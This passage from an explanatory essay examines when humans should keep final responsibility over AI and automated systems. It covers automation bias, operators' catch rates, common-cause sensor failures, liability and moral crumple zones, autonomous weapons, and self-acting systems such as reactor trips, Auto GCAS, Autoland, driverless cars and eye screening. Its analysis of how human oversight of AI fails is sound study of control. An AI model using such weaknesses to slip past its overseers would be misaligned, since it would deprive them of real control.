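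That is a relative fall of about 21% after only three months. If the waterworks operator's catch rate fell by the same proportion, from 90% to 71%, he would miss 29% of the bad doses instead of 10%. The AI would then have to produce bad doses about a third as often to keep the town as safe.

The study cannot show that the AI caused the decline. It compared two three-month periods without assigning doctors or patients at random, so differences between the patients or the seasons could also explain the result. According to Scientific American, Budzyń and colleagues say that continuous exposure to such tools can leave doctors less motivated and less focused, so the decline may not reflect a loss of skill. Retraining might restore lost skill but do little to restore concentration.

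For beginners, the effect may be the opposite. Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues (2025), in *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training*, report that training with such a system improved trainees' later colonoscopies. Their study was also retrospective and covered only six doctors. Both results could be true, since a beginner may learn from the growths the AI highlights while an expert gets less practice at finding them alone. Either way, a catch rate measured when an AI is installed may be out of date a few months later.

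### When people do control a failure

The day before the Lion Air crash, the same aircraft had the same failure on a flight from Bali to Jakarta, and the crew brought it under control. Indonesian investigators found that the captain noticed the aircraft repeatedly trimming nose-down by itself. He cut the power to the system that moved the tail surface, restored it, saw the problem return and cut it again. The crew then flew on to Jakarta, adjusting the surface by hand. They were able to see what the aircraft was doing and stop it even though nobody had told them about MCAS.

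They also had help from a third pilot in the cockpit, who could think about the cause while the other two flew. An ordinary flight would not have had a third pilot. Of the three crews known to have faced this failure, one controlled it. Three cases are too few to estimate a rate, but they show that an aircraft maker could not count on crews to respond correctly. After landing, the successful crew reported some of the symptoms but did not mention the stall warning or that they had cut the power. As a result, the next crew took over the aircraft without an explanation of its most dangerous fault.

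*A conceptual framework for automation disengagements* collects drivers' accounts of taking control from Tesla's driver-assistance systems. One driver stopped at a railway crossing, where the car's screen showed a line of lorries. The image disappeared and the car began to accelerate towards a moving train, so he braked. Another driver avoided an object missing from the screen because his fiancée saw it and told him. People who failed to intervene and died could not give accounts, so these stories are poor evidence of how often drivers succeed, but they help to show what success depends on.

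In both cases, somebody looked at the road rather than at the car's picture of it. The drivers could also act without asking anyone, and could make the car safe with a single movement of the foot. An operator who must telephone a manager before closing a valve, or work through several screens to find the right control, may know what is wrong and still act too late. A designer can shorten that delay more easily than the time an operator needs to notice or understand a failure.

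Operators need time most when a failure is unfamiliar, which is why nuclear regulators limit how soon after an alarm a plant's designers may rely on them to act. Other work can use up that time. In a storm, for example, the waterworks operator may have 20 other alarms to handle just when the AI is most likely to be wrong. But having too little to do is also a problem, so a plant cannot simply minimize the operator's workload.

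Practice helps if it resembles the failure. According to The Straits Times' *Why it's hard for humans to have the final say over AI*, airlines have learned to train pilots in how each mode of automation works and can fail, and to encourage them to fly by hand now and then. At the waterworks, the operator could set the doses himself one day a week and see the AI's proposals only in the evening. He would keep his skill, and comparing his doses with the AI's would provide some of the feedback Berger and colleagues recommend.

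### The operator's catch rate at the waterworks

The waterworks was designed on the assumption that the operator catches 90% of dangerous doses. Very experienced radiologists corrected 46% of the wrong suggestions in Dratsch's experiment, so 50% is a more cautious starting figure, although checking X-rays is a different job. At 50%, five times as many bad doses get past the operator, and the AI must be five times as reliable to compensate:

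| | Operator catches 90% | Operator catches 50% |
|---|---|---|
| Limit on dangerous doses | One in 1,000 years | One in 5,000 years |
| Failure-free plant-years needed to support it | 3,000 | 15,000 |
| Band in IEC 61508 | SIL 2 | SIL 3 |

AIST expects designers to rearrange a system that would need a learned component at level 3, so the lower catch rate turns a barely acceptable design into an unacceptable one. The figures do not account for draining the tank. If the staff drain 90% of the batches the operator misses, the limit eases to one dangerous dose in 500 years, which is still five times stricter than with the better operator.

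Even the 50% figure holds only if the operator can see that something is wrong. Suppose he relies on the AI's own display, and mud has covered the sensor that measures how cloudy the river is. The AI receives a reading for clear water and leaves the dose too low. The display shows clear water and a normal dose, and any explanation the AI gives will be based on the same false reading. The operator can check every figure carefully and find nothing wrong. This is a common-cause failure, in which one cause defeats two safeguards that the designers counted as independent.

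Let s be the share of dangerous doses whose cause also falsifies what the operator sees. If he catches none of those and 90% of the rest, then:

$$C = 0.9 \times (1 - s)$$

If s, the share of bad doses hidden from the operator, is only 10%, his catch rate falls to 81% and he misses nearly twice as many bad doses as the designers assumed. If s is 50%, he catches 45%. Even a perfect operator would miss all the hidden doses, so more training or concentration would not help with them. He needs information that does not pass through the AI or its sensors, such as a separate chlorine meter at the tank or a window from which he can see the river.

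The staged failures proposed earlier for measuring the operator's catch rate have to include this kind of error. The trainers should give the same false reading to the AI and the display, then see whether he finds the problem some other way. If they only lower the dose while his screen correctly shows a muddy river, they repeat the mistake in Boeing's simulator tests and overestimate how many real failures he would catch.

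## Should a human keep final responsibility?

The operator at the hypothetical waterworks may miss half of the bad doses, and more if a muddy sensor gives both him and the AI false readings. His employer may still give him final responsibility, meaning both the authority to decide or override and the duty to answer for the result. Five arguments support doing so. Some depend on how well people catch errors, but others would apply even if the AI were more reliable than any operator.

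### Power, control and liability

"Final responsibility" combines three things that different people can hold: authority, causal control and liability. A person has authority if the rules allow them to overrule the AI. They have causal control if they can actually change what happens, which requires time, information and working equipment. They have liability if others may blame, punish or sue them for the result.

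A US federal regulation makes the pilot in command directly responsible for the aircraft and the final authority over it, and courts have consistently upheld this. Elish (2019), in *Moral Crumple Zones*, points out that although pilots now share control with automation, their responsibility has not shrunk to match.

Whether an operator can be held responsible also depends on the kind of liability. *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven, 2018) notes that some civil liability requires only causal control over events, whereas criminal responsibility usually also requires knowledge, intention, capacity and opportunity. If the operator had no way of knowing that a dose was wrong, a court might order his employer to compensate the town but would find it hard to convict him of a crime.

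### Two different kinds of mistake

The simplest argument treats the person as a second check:

1. People and AI tend to make mistakes on different cases.
2. A person with the final say can therefore correct some of the AI's mistakes.
3. So the system is safer if a person has the final say.

The conclusion doesn't follow, because the operator may also spoil good outputs, as the earlier formula for human review allowed. If p is the AI's rate of dangerous errors, C the share he catches and b the rate at which he turns safe outputs into dangerous ones, his review makes the system safer only if:

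$$b < \frac{p\,C}{1-p}$$

If the AI sets ten bad doses a year and an operator catches half of them, he prevents more bad doses than he causes only if he turns a safe dose into a bad one less than once in about 7,000 decisions. If a better AI sets only one bad dose a year, the limit falls to once in about 70,000 decisions, or once in two years. This argument for giving the operator the final say therefore gets weaker as the AI improves.

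*The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (Green, 2021) reviews evidence that people usually make results worse when they depart from an algorithm's advice. In several American jurisdictions, for example, judges often overrode recommendations to release defendants before trial. They were also often harsher on Black defendants than on white defendants with the same risk score.

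A human override can do great damage in a plant. At the Three Mile Island nuclear power station in 1979, a valve stuck open and cooling water drained away. Auxiliary pumps started automatically, but the operators shut them off because they thought there was too much water. More than a third of the reactor's core melted. Elish explains that the control room had no direct display of the cooling water's level, so the operators had to infer it from a tank, which stayed full.

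A designer can respond by giving the operator a narrower power. *Formalising Human-in-the-Loop* (Chiodo, Müller and colleagues, 2025) describes an arrangement in which a person can stop the machine but cannot otherwise affect its output. If the waterworks operator could close the tank's outlet but not choose a dose, his mistakes would interrupt the supply instead of making people ill. This works only where stopping is safe. The operators at Three Mile Island stopped something that should have kept running. The argument is therefore stronger for letting a person bring the system to a safe state than for letting a person make every decision.

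### Situations nobody specified

People may also understand a situation that the AI's developers never considered:

1. No specification or training set covers everything that can happen.
2. A person can sometimes recognise a new situation and knows what the system is meant to achieve.
3. So a person should be able to overrule the AI.

*Human oversight won't solve AI warfare's risks* (Keating, 2026) gives the best-known example. In 1983, a computerised warning system showed the Soviet officer Stanislav Petrov an apparent American missile launch. He correctly judged the warning to be false and did not alert his superiors.

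Petrov is famous because he was right, so his case can't show how often people judge such warnings correctly. Unfamiliar situations are difficult for people too. In 2009, ice blocked the airspeed sensors of Air France Flight 447 over the Atlantic, and the autopilot returned control to the pilots. One of them raised the nose when he should have lowered it, and the aircraft stalled. The nose was soon so high that the computer treated the sensor readings as invalid and the stall warning stopped. Whenever a pilot correctly lowered the nose, the readings became valid and the warning restarted. The aircraft hit the sea four minutes and 20 seconds after the sensors froze, killing all 228 people on board.

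People can also use their understanding earlier, when they have more time. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven ask whether a system's behaviour "tracks" the relevant facts and human reasons, meaning that the behaviour would change if those facts or reasons changed. Their example is a program that learned to tell wolves from huskies in photographs by looking for snow in the background. It classified new pictures well, but it would have called a husky in the snow a wolf. A dosing AI might similarly have learned to raise the dose in autumn rather than when the water is muddy. Its designers could discover this by testing it on a muddy river in June, and could restrict it to conditions in which they had checked its behaviour.

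A system can be under what Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven call meaningful human control even when it does not track the operator's own reasons, as long as it responds sufficiently to the relevant reasons of other people, such as designers or lawmakers. The argument from new situations is therefore a strong reason for people to decide where the AI may operate and when to stop it, but a weaker reason to make one operator judge every case.

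### Somebody has to answer for the harm

*The responsibility gap* (Matthias, 2004) explains that people assign responsibility for ordinary machines to the person who had control. If someone burns down his house while using a candle normally, he is responsible, but if the candle explodes, its maker is.

A machine that keeps learning breaks this link. Matthias imagines a lift system that learns from the movement of people in an office tower and leaves an executive waiting on the 34th floor for half an hour, making him miss an important meeting. The maker can say that the system had changed since it left the factory and that nobody could have predicted this result. Such a system learns by trial and error, so its makers have to accept some mistakes. If nobody else had control either, there is a responsibility gap, in which harm has occurred but holding anyone responsible would be unjust.

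Many people want to fill the gap with an operator:

1. When an AI does serious harm, somebody should answer for it.
2. It is just to hold people responsible only for what they could control.
3. Nobody controls the individual decisions of an AI that acts by itself.
4. So a person should make the final decision and answer for it.

Matthias rejects this solution for a program that diagnoses lung cancer in places without a pathologist. He argues that nobody would need the program if an expert could check every diagnosis. This argument is too strong as a general rule, since the Polish colonoscopy centres described earlier used AI alongside experienced doctors.

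More seriously, making someone responsible for a system does not give them control over it. Elish calls operators "moral crumple zones" when they take the blame for a system they could barely control. The term comes from the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver, but a moral crumple zone protects the technology at the operator's expense.

The aftermath of Uber's fatal crash in Tempe fits this description. Within days, the local police chief said that Uber was probably not at fault and did not rule out charges against the safety driver. According to Chiodo and colleagues, criminal liability later fell on her, not the company. She could have watched the road, but Uber had given her a role that people perform badly and had switched off the car's own emergency braking.

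Certification rules can also put the blame on the human operator. Elish explains that an autopilot counts as working correctly if it gives the pilot a specified time to take over. If a bad handover then causes a crash, the autopilot has still met its standard, so the pilot is the only part of the system that can officially have failed.

Operators do not always get the blame. After the Therac-25 overdoses, newspapers and courts focused mainly on the machine and its manufacturer. Elish suggests this was partly because the overdoses became public nearly two years after the first one, when investigators had already found a software fault, and partly because the operators had almost no way of knowing that the machine had malfunctioned. The case suggests that slow, thorough investigations protect operators better than quick ones.

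Green argues that policies on human oversight make misplaced blame more likely. He examined 41 laws, proposals and other policy documents and found that none of those calling for "meaningful" oversight defined it. A government agency can therefore adopt a poor algorithm, reassure the public that a person makes the final decision, and blame that person when something goes wrong. When Detroit police arrested a man because of a false facial-recognition match, the police chief blamed sloppy detective work, although he had admitted that the system was wrong 96% of the time.

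Defenders of human responsibility can answer by looking for someone who had real control earlier. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven compare this to a drunk driver, who may be unable to drive safely at the time of the crash but is responsible for having chosen to drink. Their "tracing" condition requires at least one person involved in designing or using the system to understand both what it can do and that others may rightly hold them responsible for its effects.

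The same person has to meet both parts of this condition. For example, the engineers who built the dosing AI might know it has been exposed to few storms but assume the waterworks manager will deal with that. The manager might know she is responsible for the water but believe the AI can handle storms. Each of them would then meet only one part of the condition. The engineers could fix this by telling her about the AI's limited exposure to storms before she decides whether to use it.

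### What changes if the organisation or the maker is liable

The waterworks company decides how many people work at night, which alarms they have and whether to buy a separate chlorine meter. Suppose the meter costs 20,000 a year and reduces the expected compensation for contaminated water from 100,000 a year to 30,000. If the company pays the compensation, buying the meter saves it a net 50,000 a year. If only the operator is liable, the meter costs the company 20,000 a year and saves it nothing, so the company has less incentive to buy it. The operator then has the strongest reason to want the meter but no budget to buy it, and he could never compensate a whole town.

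If only the company or only the maker were liable, the other would have less reason to do its part, which is staffing the night shift properly for the company and improving the training data for the maker. Chiodo and colleagues suggest that courts could learn from British cases about workers who developed a deadly cancer after several employers exposed them to asbestos. Nobody could tell which exposure had caused the disease, so the court made each employer liable in proportion to its share of the exposure. If the missing storm data accounted for three quarters of the risk at the waterworks and the missing meter for the rest, the maker would pay three quarters of the compensation.

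Compensation alone may not make anyone more careful, because a company can treat it as a business expense. A senior person with the authority and money to change the system should therefore also answer for the decision to use it. Green proposes that before an agency uses an algorithm, it should have to justify it in writing and show evidence that the planned human oversight works, and that the public should be able to review and reject the proposal. Operators would still answer for their own misconduct. Chiodo and colleagues, who defend operators, make an exception for deliberate malice and serious negligence.

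Some accidents may be nobody's fault. Matthias mentions a technician on Earth who loses a remotely controlled Mars vehicle because of a sandstorm and a 20-minute radio delay. Society covers such losses through taxes or insurance. It could do the same for some AI accidents, provided investigators first establish that nobody could reasonably have prevented them.

Liability for organisations would also lessen another problem. Chiodo and colleagues argue that there is an unavoidable trade-off between how easily a system can be explained and how easily responsibility can be assigned. They describe the person as an oracle, which in the theory of computation is an outside source that a program can consult.

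A route planner, for example, could offer a driver one route to accept or reject, or several to choose from. It could also ask her during planning when to leave, where to stop and which roads to avoid. Each question reveals something about how the program works, so a route that results from 20 questions is easier to explain. But if that route is dangerous, it is harder to tell which of her answers, or which of the program's calculations, caused the problem. If she only approves the finished route, it is clear who approved it, but the calculation behind it stays hidden.

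The trade-off is plausible, but the formal definitions do not prove that it is unavoidable. The claim that longer exchanges make it harder to tell who is responsible is argued only informally, and engineers can sometimes check whether an answer mattered by rerunning a recorded process with that answer changed. If the organisation is liable for the whole process, a court can compensate the victims without working out the effect of each answer, which it would need to do only to blame a particular person.

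### Being able to take the work back

Another argument concerns the ability to withdraw the AI:

1. An owner should be able to withdraw an AI that turns out to be faulty.
2. The owner can do so only while people are still able to do its work.
3. People lose that ability if they stop making the decisions.
4. So people should keep the final say.

As the earlier comparison with a year's trial showed, an owner who cannot withdraw an AI needs stronger evidence before deploying it. If the staff at a waterworks have forgotten how to set the doses, the owner cannot withdraw the AI even though it has an off switch, so the stricter standard applies.

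The premise that making the final decision preserves an operator's skill is weak. An operator who watches the AI or approves its doses has the final say but gets little practice at choosing a dose. The two junior pilots on Flight 447 had spent most of their flying hours in highly automated Airbuses. Elish reports that loss of skill may have been a main reason the crew did not recover from the stall.

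The argument can still hold if it concludes that the owner should keep enough people practised at running the system by hand, whoever makes the routine decisions. Suppose a company runs the same AI at ten waterworks but has only enough skilled staff to run three by hand. If the company finds a fault in the AI, it has to withdraw the AI from all ten at once, and seven will have nobody to set the doses. The company would need more trained staff, or an older and simpler dosing program kept ready for use. Giving every operator an override button would not help.

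### Decisions that no machine should make

A sufficiently reliable AI would remove much of the case for using people as a second check. It would not affect an argument that certain decisions, above all the decision to kill, should never belong to a machine:

1. Killing somebody can be justified only if a person who understands what it means has judged it to be right.
2. A machine cannot make that kind of judgement, however accurately it selects targets.
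3. So a person must make the decision to kill.

Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven distinguish three objections to autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without further human intervention. The first is that robots cannot yet reliably distinguish civilians from combatants or judge whether an attack is proportionate. Better robots could answer that objection. The second is that there may be nobody responsible for a war crime that such a weapon commits. Accuracy alone cannot answer this, because there may still be nobody responsible for the rare mistakes of a very accurate weapon, but better training, law and command structures might. The third is that delegating the decision to attack is wrong in itself, and neither kind of improvement would answer it. The Holy See has taken this position.

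Requiring a human to make the final decision could lead to more deaths. Suppose human soldiers wrongly attack civilians in 20 of every 1,000 strikes, while a machine would do so in five. Requiring a human decision would then lead to 15 more wrongful strikes per 1,000. These figures are invented, but anyone who supports the requirement has to say what they would do if such figures were real.

People who want a human to keep final responsibility might argue that the number of mistakes isn't the only thing that matters, and that a person whose life is at stake is owed a human judgement, much as a defendant is owed a judge. Another common argument is that machines will never be accurate enough in a real war. That may be true, but it is an argument about reliability and doesn't depend on that principle. A good way to tell which argument someone is making is to ask whether convincing test results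 would change their mind.

The principle also leaves open how close to the killing the human decision must be. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven describe a disagreement between Asaro, who thinks a person must decide on each attack shortly before it happens, and Roorda, who thinks a commander can decide earlier by following proper targeting procedures. They agree with Roorda that people can control an action from a distance in time or space. But they doubt that commanders currently understand autonomous weapons well enough, since a commander must consider the weapon's accuracy, the civilians nearby, the chance that the enemy has tampered with its software, and whether anyone could switch it off in time.

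Conversely, a person can make each decision immediately before an attack and still have little control. Keating cites a report by the Israeli magazine *+972* that soldiers in Gaza often acted as a "rubber stamp" for Lavender, an AI system that identified targets, despite evidence that it was wrong up to 10% of the time. If reviewers approved all of 1,000 targets, as many as 100 could be mistakes. Such approval satisfies neither the argument from reliability nor the argument of principle, because nobody has really judged whether the killing is right.

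Governments have found it easiest to agree about nuclear weapons. According to Keating, the United States and China jointly stated in 2024 that AI should not have the authority to launch them. A nuclear strike is irreversible, and developers cannot test an AI on a representative sample of real nuclear attacks because no such sample exists. The reliability argument against giving AI this authority is therefore almost as lasting as the argument of principle, and the two governments did not have to agree on which argument was right.

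The disagreement continues for other weapons. The Straits Times reports that the distinction between fully autonomous weapons and those under human control was one source of a dispute in 2026 between the US government and Anthropic, which develops the AI model Claude. Whether a supplier's restriction on autonomous weapons could end depends on the reason for it. A supplier that thinks its model is not reliable enough can say what evidence would satisfy it, and could lift the restriction once it has that evidence, but no test would be enough for a supplier that objects to machines killing people at all. A contract that only requires "human control" would not settle which objection applies, or ensure that the person in control had enough time and information.

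A ban on letting AI launch weapons also doesn't cover the information people use to make the decision. In September 2026, CNN reported that the US military had nearly boarded a Chinese ship in the Middle East earlier that year because of a false intelligence report. Ynet's *AI error nearly led US to seize Chinese ship* recounts that an analyst had entered information about the ship's cargo into a chatbot, which wrongly identified the cargo as parts for a nuclear weapons programme. The analyst then used AI again to format the findings as an official intelligence report, so they looked like the reports commanders were used to trusting.

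Armed personnel were preparing to board and aircraft were already in the air when officials examined the report more closely and found the error. The Standard's *Flawed AI-linked intel almost led US to board China ship* notes that CNN relied on four anonymous sources, one of whom said the report "almost started a war". The account therefore needs some caution. CNN also could not establish what the ship was carrying.

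If the account is accurate, people made every decision in this case, including calling off the operation. This supports keeping people in charge, because they found the mistake while it was still reversible. But they found it only shortly before the boarding, after the false report had circulated through the military. The commanders had the power to decide from the beginning, but to have real control over the mistake, they also needed to know that the claim about the cargo came from a chatbot and to have somebody check it against the original documents.

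## When may a machine act without a human's final say?

Some machines already act without human approval, and a few can override the person in charge. Automatic reactor shutdown, a fighter aircraft's automatic pull-up and an emergency landing system for small aircraft are conventional automation, which follows rules that engineers wrote. Driverless cars and an eye-screening program use AI.

### Thirty minutes without the operators

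When the pressure, power or another measurement in a nuclear reactor leaves its set limits, the protection system inserts rods that stop the chain reaction. In its guide for inspectors, *Early initiation of safety systems* (2024), Britain's Office for Nuclear Regulation expects safety systems to start automatically for any fault that needs a response within about 30 minutes, and expects the plant to stay safe without human help for that time.

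The clock starts when the operators first get an indication that the safety system is needed. Designers may count on an operator's action only if:

$$\max(30,\ t_{\text{ready}}) + t_{\text{act}} \le t_{\text{available}}$$

Here t_ready is how many minutes the operators need to notice the fault, diagnose it and plan a response, and t_act is how long the response takes. If they need 12 minutes to get ready and eight more to act, the designers still have to show that the plant can wait 38 minutes. International Atomic Energy Agency guidance also gives 30 minutes as an example for control-room actions, and 60 for actions elsewhere in the plant.

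ONR bases the limit on the premise that people are most likely to make mistakes just after an accident begins, when they are under stress and face many alarms they do not yet understand. The limit does not come from measurements of how fast operators respond. ONR accepts exceptions for simple tasks. For example, a crane driver who is already controlling the load may get credit for reacting sooner, because the right response to every alarm is to stop the crane.

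Operators may start a safety system early or step in if it fails, but the design should prevent them from cancelling a correct action while the protection signal is still active. At Three Mile Island, operators cancelled such an action when they shut off pumps that were supplying the reactor with water.

*Item B-17*, a US Nuclear Regulatory Commission record, gives a rough idea of how much automation might improve reliability. In 1982 the Commission's analysts assumed that automatic safety controls fail about once in 10,000 demands, while trained operators fail about once in 100 in the stressful early period and once in 1,000 later. The Commission considered requiring more automation, at an estimated cost of $72 million, but closed the issue in 2000 without new requirements because plants had improved their training and emergency procedures.

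A shut-down reactor is safe only while something keeps cooling it, because the fuel still produces heat. However, the main loss from an unneeded shutdown is electricity, so designers can set the limits cautiously and accept some false alarms.

The protection system's authority is also narrow, because it stops the reactor but doesn't run it. Mascherona, Puisa and colleagues (2025) write in *Automation criterion for Small Modular Reactors* that control of a hazardous reactor process by a machine alone is "yet to be seen". They consider the handover between machine and human a major hazard. At Arkansas Nuclear One in 2010, staff did not finish switching a control rod from automatic to manual control, and the reactor's power rose too high within about 40 seconds.

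### A fighter that pulls up by itself

The US Air Force's Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System, or Auto GCAS, takes control from a pilot who is about to fly into the ground. It works by conventional means, although Harel, in *AI Challenges in Emergency Control Design*, cites it as a demonstration of what AI can do. The system predicts the aircraft's path and compares it with a stored terrain map. If a crash is imminent, it rolls the wings level and pulls up at 5 g, then returns control to the pilot.

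Airman Magazine's *Point Of Recovery* describes an F-16 student who lost consciousness during a turn of more than 8 g. His jet fell from an altitude of over three miles to below 4,400 feet in seconds. His instructor, flying nearby, saw the jet falling and called on him to recover, but could do nothing else. Auto GCAS pulled the aircraft up when the student was less than four seconds from death. Only the cockpit display recording, watched after the flight, showed that he had passed out.

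*Trust-Based Analysis of an Air Force Collision Avoidance System* (Lyons, Ho and colleagues, 2015) lists the designers' three principles in order of priority: do no harm to the pilot or aircraft, do not interfere with the mission, and avoid collisions. This order makes sense because a violent pull-up at the wrong moment can be dangerous, and because pilots would probably switch off a system that often interrupted them and so lose its protection.

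To find out when pilots would accept an automatic pull-up, the developers had them fly towards terrain and pull up manually at the last moment they found comfortable. This gave the time before impact after which an automatic pull-up would no longer be a nuisance. The nuisance budget is the interval between that moment and the last one at which a full-strength pull-up would still clear the ground, and the system acts within it. An alert pilot would normally have pulled up by then, so the system seldom overrules a deliberate choice.

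In testing, the system made 1,670 automatic pull-ups on 103 flights without a failure. By the rule of three, that supports a failure rate below about one in 550, if the trials were independent and resembled real emergencies. Air Force Research Laboratory's *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance* credits the system with saving 11 aircraft and 12 pilots since September 2014. Lockheed Martin's *Auto GCAS*, a page by one of the system's developers, reports 12 aircraft and 13 pilots saved. These counts don't give a success rate, but the crashes it prevented would very probably have been fatal.

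Withholding authority from the machine also did harm. The system worked by the early 1990s, but an analysis of accident data then led the programme to stop. In 2003, Pete Mapes, an Air Force colonel and physician, found that the study he was given lacked the flying hours needed to turn numbers of accidents into rates. When he added them, he found that most deaths in fighter and attack aircraft occurred because pilots reacted too slowly or were incapacitated. AIAA's *Navy and Marines Corps Set to Install Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance Systems* (2025) reports that the US Navy and Marine Corps are now fitting such systems to their F/A-18s and admit that the technology could have prevented several fatal crashes.

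Garmin's Autoland, an emergency system for smaller aircraft, takes over for much longer. BNT's *За първи път автопилот самостоятелно приземи самолет*, a report by Bulgaria's national broadcaster, describes its first complete use in a real emergency, over Colorado on 20 December 2025. A Beechcraft 200 with two pilots and no passengers lost cabin pressure, and Autoland switched itself on. It chose an airport, told the control tower it was 19 minutes from the runway, and landed safely. The pilots had put on oxygen masks and were able to fly, but they decided to leave the system on and stand ready to take over if it made a mistake.

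*More Than 2,500 Aircraft Now Equipped With Garmin Autoland* (Daleo, 2026) reports that the system still had only one recorded real-world activation, which succeeded. One success in one attempt shows with 95% confidence only that the system works at least 5% of the time, so its owners have to rely almost entirely on its testing and certification.

### Driverless cars

In a driverless taxi, an AI steers and brakes, and nobody on board can provide the driver control that ISO 26262 takes into account. Remote staff at the American company Waymo can respond to a stuck car's request for guidance, such as how to get round a blocked road, but the car continues to drive itself. The staff can do almost nothing if a child runs into the road.

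Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues (2025) compared Waymo's crashes over 56.7 million driverless miles, up to January 2025, with those of human drivers in the same cities. They took the human rates from police records, adjusting for where the cars drove and for unreported injuries. Waymo's cars had 85% fewer crashes involving serious injury or death and 92% fewer that injured pedestrians.

The researchers worked for Waymo or with it, and the size of the advantage depends partly on their adjustments. The human average also includes drunk and exhausted drivers, so beating it does not show that the AI drives better than a careful, sober person. The evidence on injuries is much stronger than the evidence on deaths, and the safety engineer Philip Koopman has repeatedly warned against drawing conclusions about deaths from so few miles. At the American death rate used earlier, human drivers would be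 expected to have about 0.6 deaths in 56.7 million miles, and about 1.4 in the 127 million miles Waymo had reported by September 2025.

A car can usually reach a safe state by stopping, but not always. In San Francisco in October 2023, a human-driven car hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless Cruise car. The Cruise car hit her and stopped, then tried to pull over with her trapped underneath and dragged her about 20 feet. Pulling over is normally the cautious thing to do, but the AI had misclassified the type of crash.

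Stopping can also fail as a safe state when many cars do it at once. In December 2025, a power cut darkened traffic lights across much of San Francisco. Waymo's cars were designed to treat dark lights as four-way stops, but some sent requests for confirmation to remote staff. So many requests arrived together that answers were delayed, and stationary cars added to the traffic jams. Remote help that is adequate for one car may therefore be too slow when the same event causes a hundred cars to need it.

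UN Regulation 157, adopted in 2020, covers cars that drive themselves on motorways but still have a driver who can take over. The car must normally give the driver at least ten seconds to respond to a takeover request before it begins to stop. For cars without such a driver, the UN's vehicle-regulation forum has worked on a broader set of rules, with a vote planned for June 2026. The draft relies heavily on a safety case, the manufacturer's written argument, supported by evidence, that the car is safe enough. It also includes audits, tests and monitoring on the road.

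A driverless taxi has no driver to blame when it causes a crash, so responsibility falls more clearly on the company. Cruise lost its California permits after a 2023 crash, and later agreed to pay a $500,000 criminal fine for giving federal investigators a false report about it.

### Screening for diabetic eye disease

Diabetic retinopathy is damage that diabetes causes to the blood vessels at the back of the eye, and it can lead to permanent loss of sight. In 2018 the US Food and Drug Administration authorised IDx-DR, an AI used in ordinary doctors' offices that examines photographs of the eye for signs of this disease and gives a result without a specialist's review.

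In the trial behind the approval, Abràmoff, Lavin and colleagues (2018) recruited 900 people with diabetes at ten primary care sites and obtained complete results for 819. They compared the AI's results with a specialist reading centre's, which were based on wider photographs and additional scans. The AI identified 87.2% of the people with more than mild disease (its sensitivity) and correctly cleared 90.7% of the others (its specificity). Abràmoff founded the company that makes the AI, though the trial's design and independent grading limited the company's influence on the results.

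If 100 of every 1,000 people screened have the disease, the AI would miss about 13 of those 100 and refer about 84 people who do not have it. Those 84 lose some time and may worry, but a specialist examines them before any treatment. Nobody checks the negative results, so the AI acts alone only when it clears a patient. As with the pipe-inspection AI that grades corrosion, the errors that no human checks matter most.

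A patient whom the AI clears should return for another test in about a year. Retinopathy usually develops slowly, so doctors often get a second chance to catch it before the patient loses any sight. If the errors in the two years were independent, the AI would miss only about two of the original 13 again. But whatever hid the disease in the first photograph may hide it in the next, and some patients will not come back.

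Many people with diabetes skip their eye examinations, so the alternative to the AI is often no screening. A test that finds 87% of cases is a large improvement on that, even if the best specialists would find more. The company has accepted liability for errors when doctors use its AI as intended, which is fair because a family doctor who cannot interpret the photographs cannot catch those errors.

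### Five points of comparison

| System | Time available | Safe state | Can people undo its errors? | Evidence of reliability | Who answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reactor shutdown (conventional) | Often minutes or less | Shut down, with cooling | An unneeded shutdown, yes; a missed one, perhaps not | Engineering analysis and testing | The plant's licensee |
| Auto GCAS (conventional) | Seconds | None in flight, only a safer path | An unneeded pull-up, usually; a missed one, no | 1,670 test pull-ups and at least 11 aircraft saved | The Air Force, as operator |
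| Autoland (conventional) | Minutes | On the ground, after landing | Pilots can take over if they are able to; not after a crash | Certification and one real emergency | Mainly the operator and maker |
| Driverless car (AI) | Often under a second | Stopped, in most places | Not if someone is badly hurt | Crash rates over 56.7 million miles | Mainly the company |
| Eye screening (AI) | Usually months | Referral to a specialist | Often, at the next test | Trial with 819 complete results | The maker, if doctors use it as intended |

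The conventional systems follow short, checkable rules for a limited task, so engineers can rely on analysis as well as testing. The two AI systems depend much more on measured results. Waymo could collect enough miles to study injuries because driving is common and most crashes are minor. The eye-screening trial could compare the AI with specialists on hundreds of patients. Engineers would have neither kind of evidence for an AI that runs a chemical plant.

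The cases also differ in whether people may cancel what the machine does. IFALPA's *Crew Awareness of & Authority Over Systems Affecting Flight Path & Energy* (2025), a position paper from an international federation of pilots' associations, says that pilots must keep ultimate authority and be able to override automated systems instantly. Auto GCAS has such an override, but the British reactor rules deny one to operators. Both positions are reasonable, because an unneeded pull-up could cause a collision with another aircraft, while an unneeded shutdown does little harm.

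### Is urgency a good enough test?

Harel proposes that automation should override a human decision only when immediate action is needed to prevent an accident. Auto GCAS fits this rule well, but the other cases show that the rule is incomplete.

When Autoland took control, the urgent question was who would fly the aircraft, since sudden loss of cabin pressure can make pilots unconscious. The landing itself was not urgent, because it was still 19 minutes away. Autoland could take over provisionally because conscious pilots could take control back. A strict version of the rule would have made Autoland wait until the aircraft was close to crashing, when it might have been too late to reach a runway. Eye screening is not urgent, but the rule doesn't apply to it because the AI overrules nobody.

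A machine can also satisfy the rule and still cause a disaster. An aircraft about to stall needs immediate correction, and a faulty sensor on Boeing's 737 MAX triggered the MCAS function as if the aircraft were about to stall. The correction was urgent only if the sensor reading was right. The rule therefore needs to account for how often the machine is wrong about an emergency and what its action does when there isn't one.

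Let q be the probability that the danger is real when the machine is about to act, and C the probability that a person would stop the accident anyway. Let L be the harm from the accident and M the harm from an unneeded intervention. If the intervention works whenever it is needed, the machine should act when:

$$q\,(1-C)\,L > (1-q)\,M$$

Suppose a device at the invented waterworks can close the tank's outlet by itself. A release of contaminated water does 1,000 units of harm, an unneeded closure does one, and the operator catches half of the bad doses. The device should close the outlet if the chance of contamination exceeds about 0.2%. If firefighters need the water for a large fire, an unneeded closure might do 500 units of harm, and the device should wait until contamination is more likely than not.

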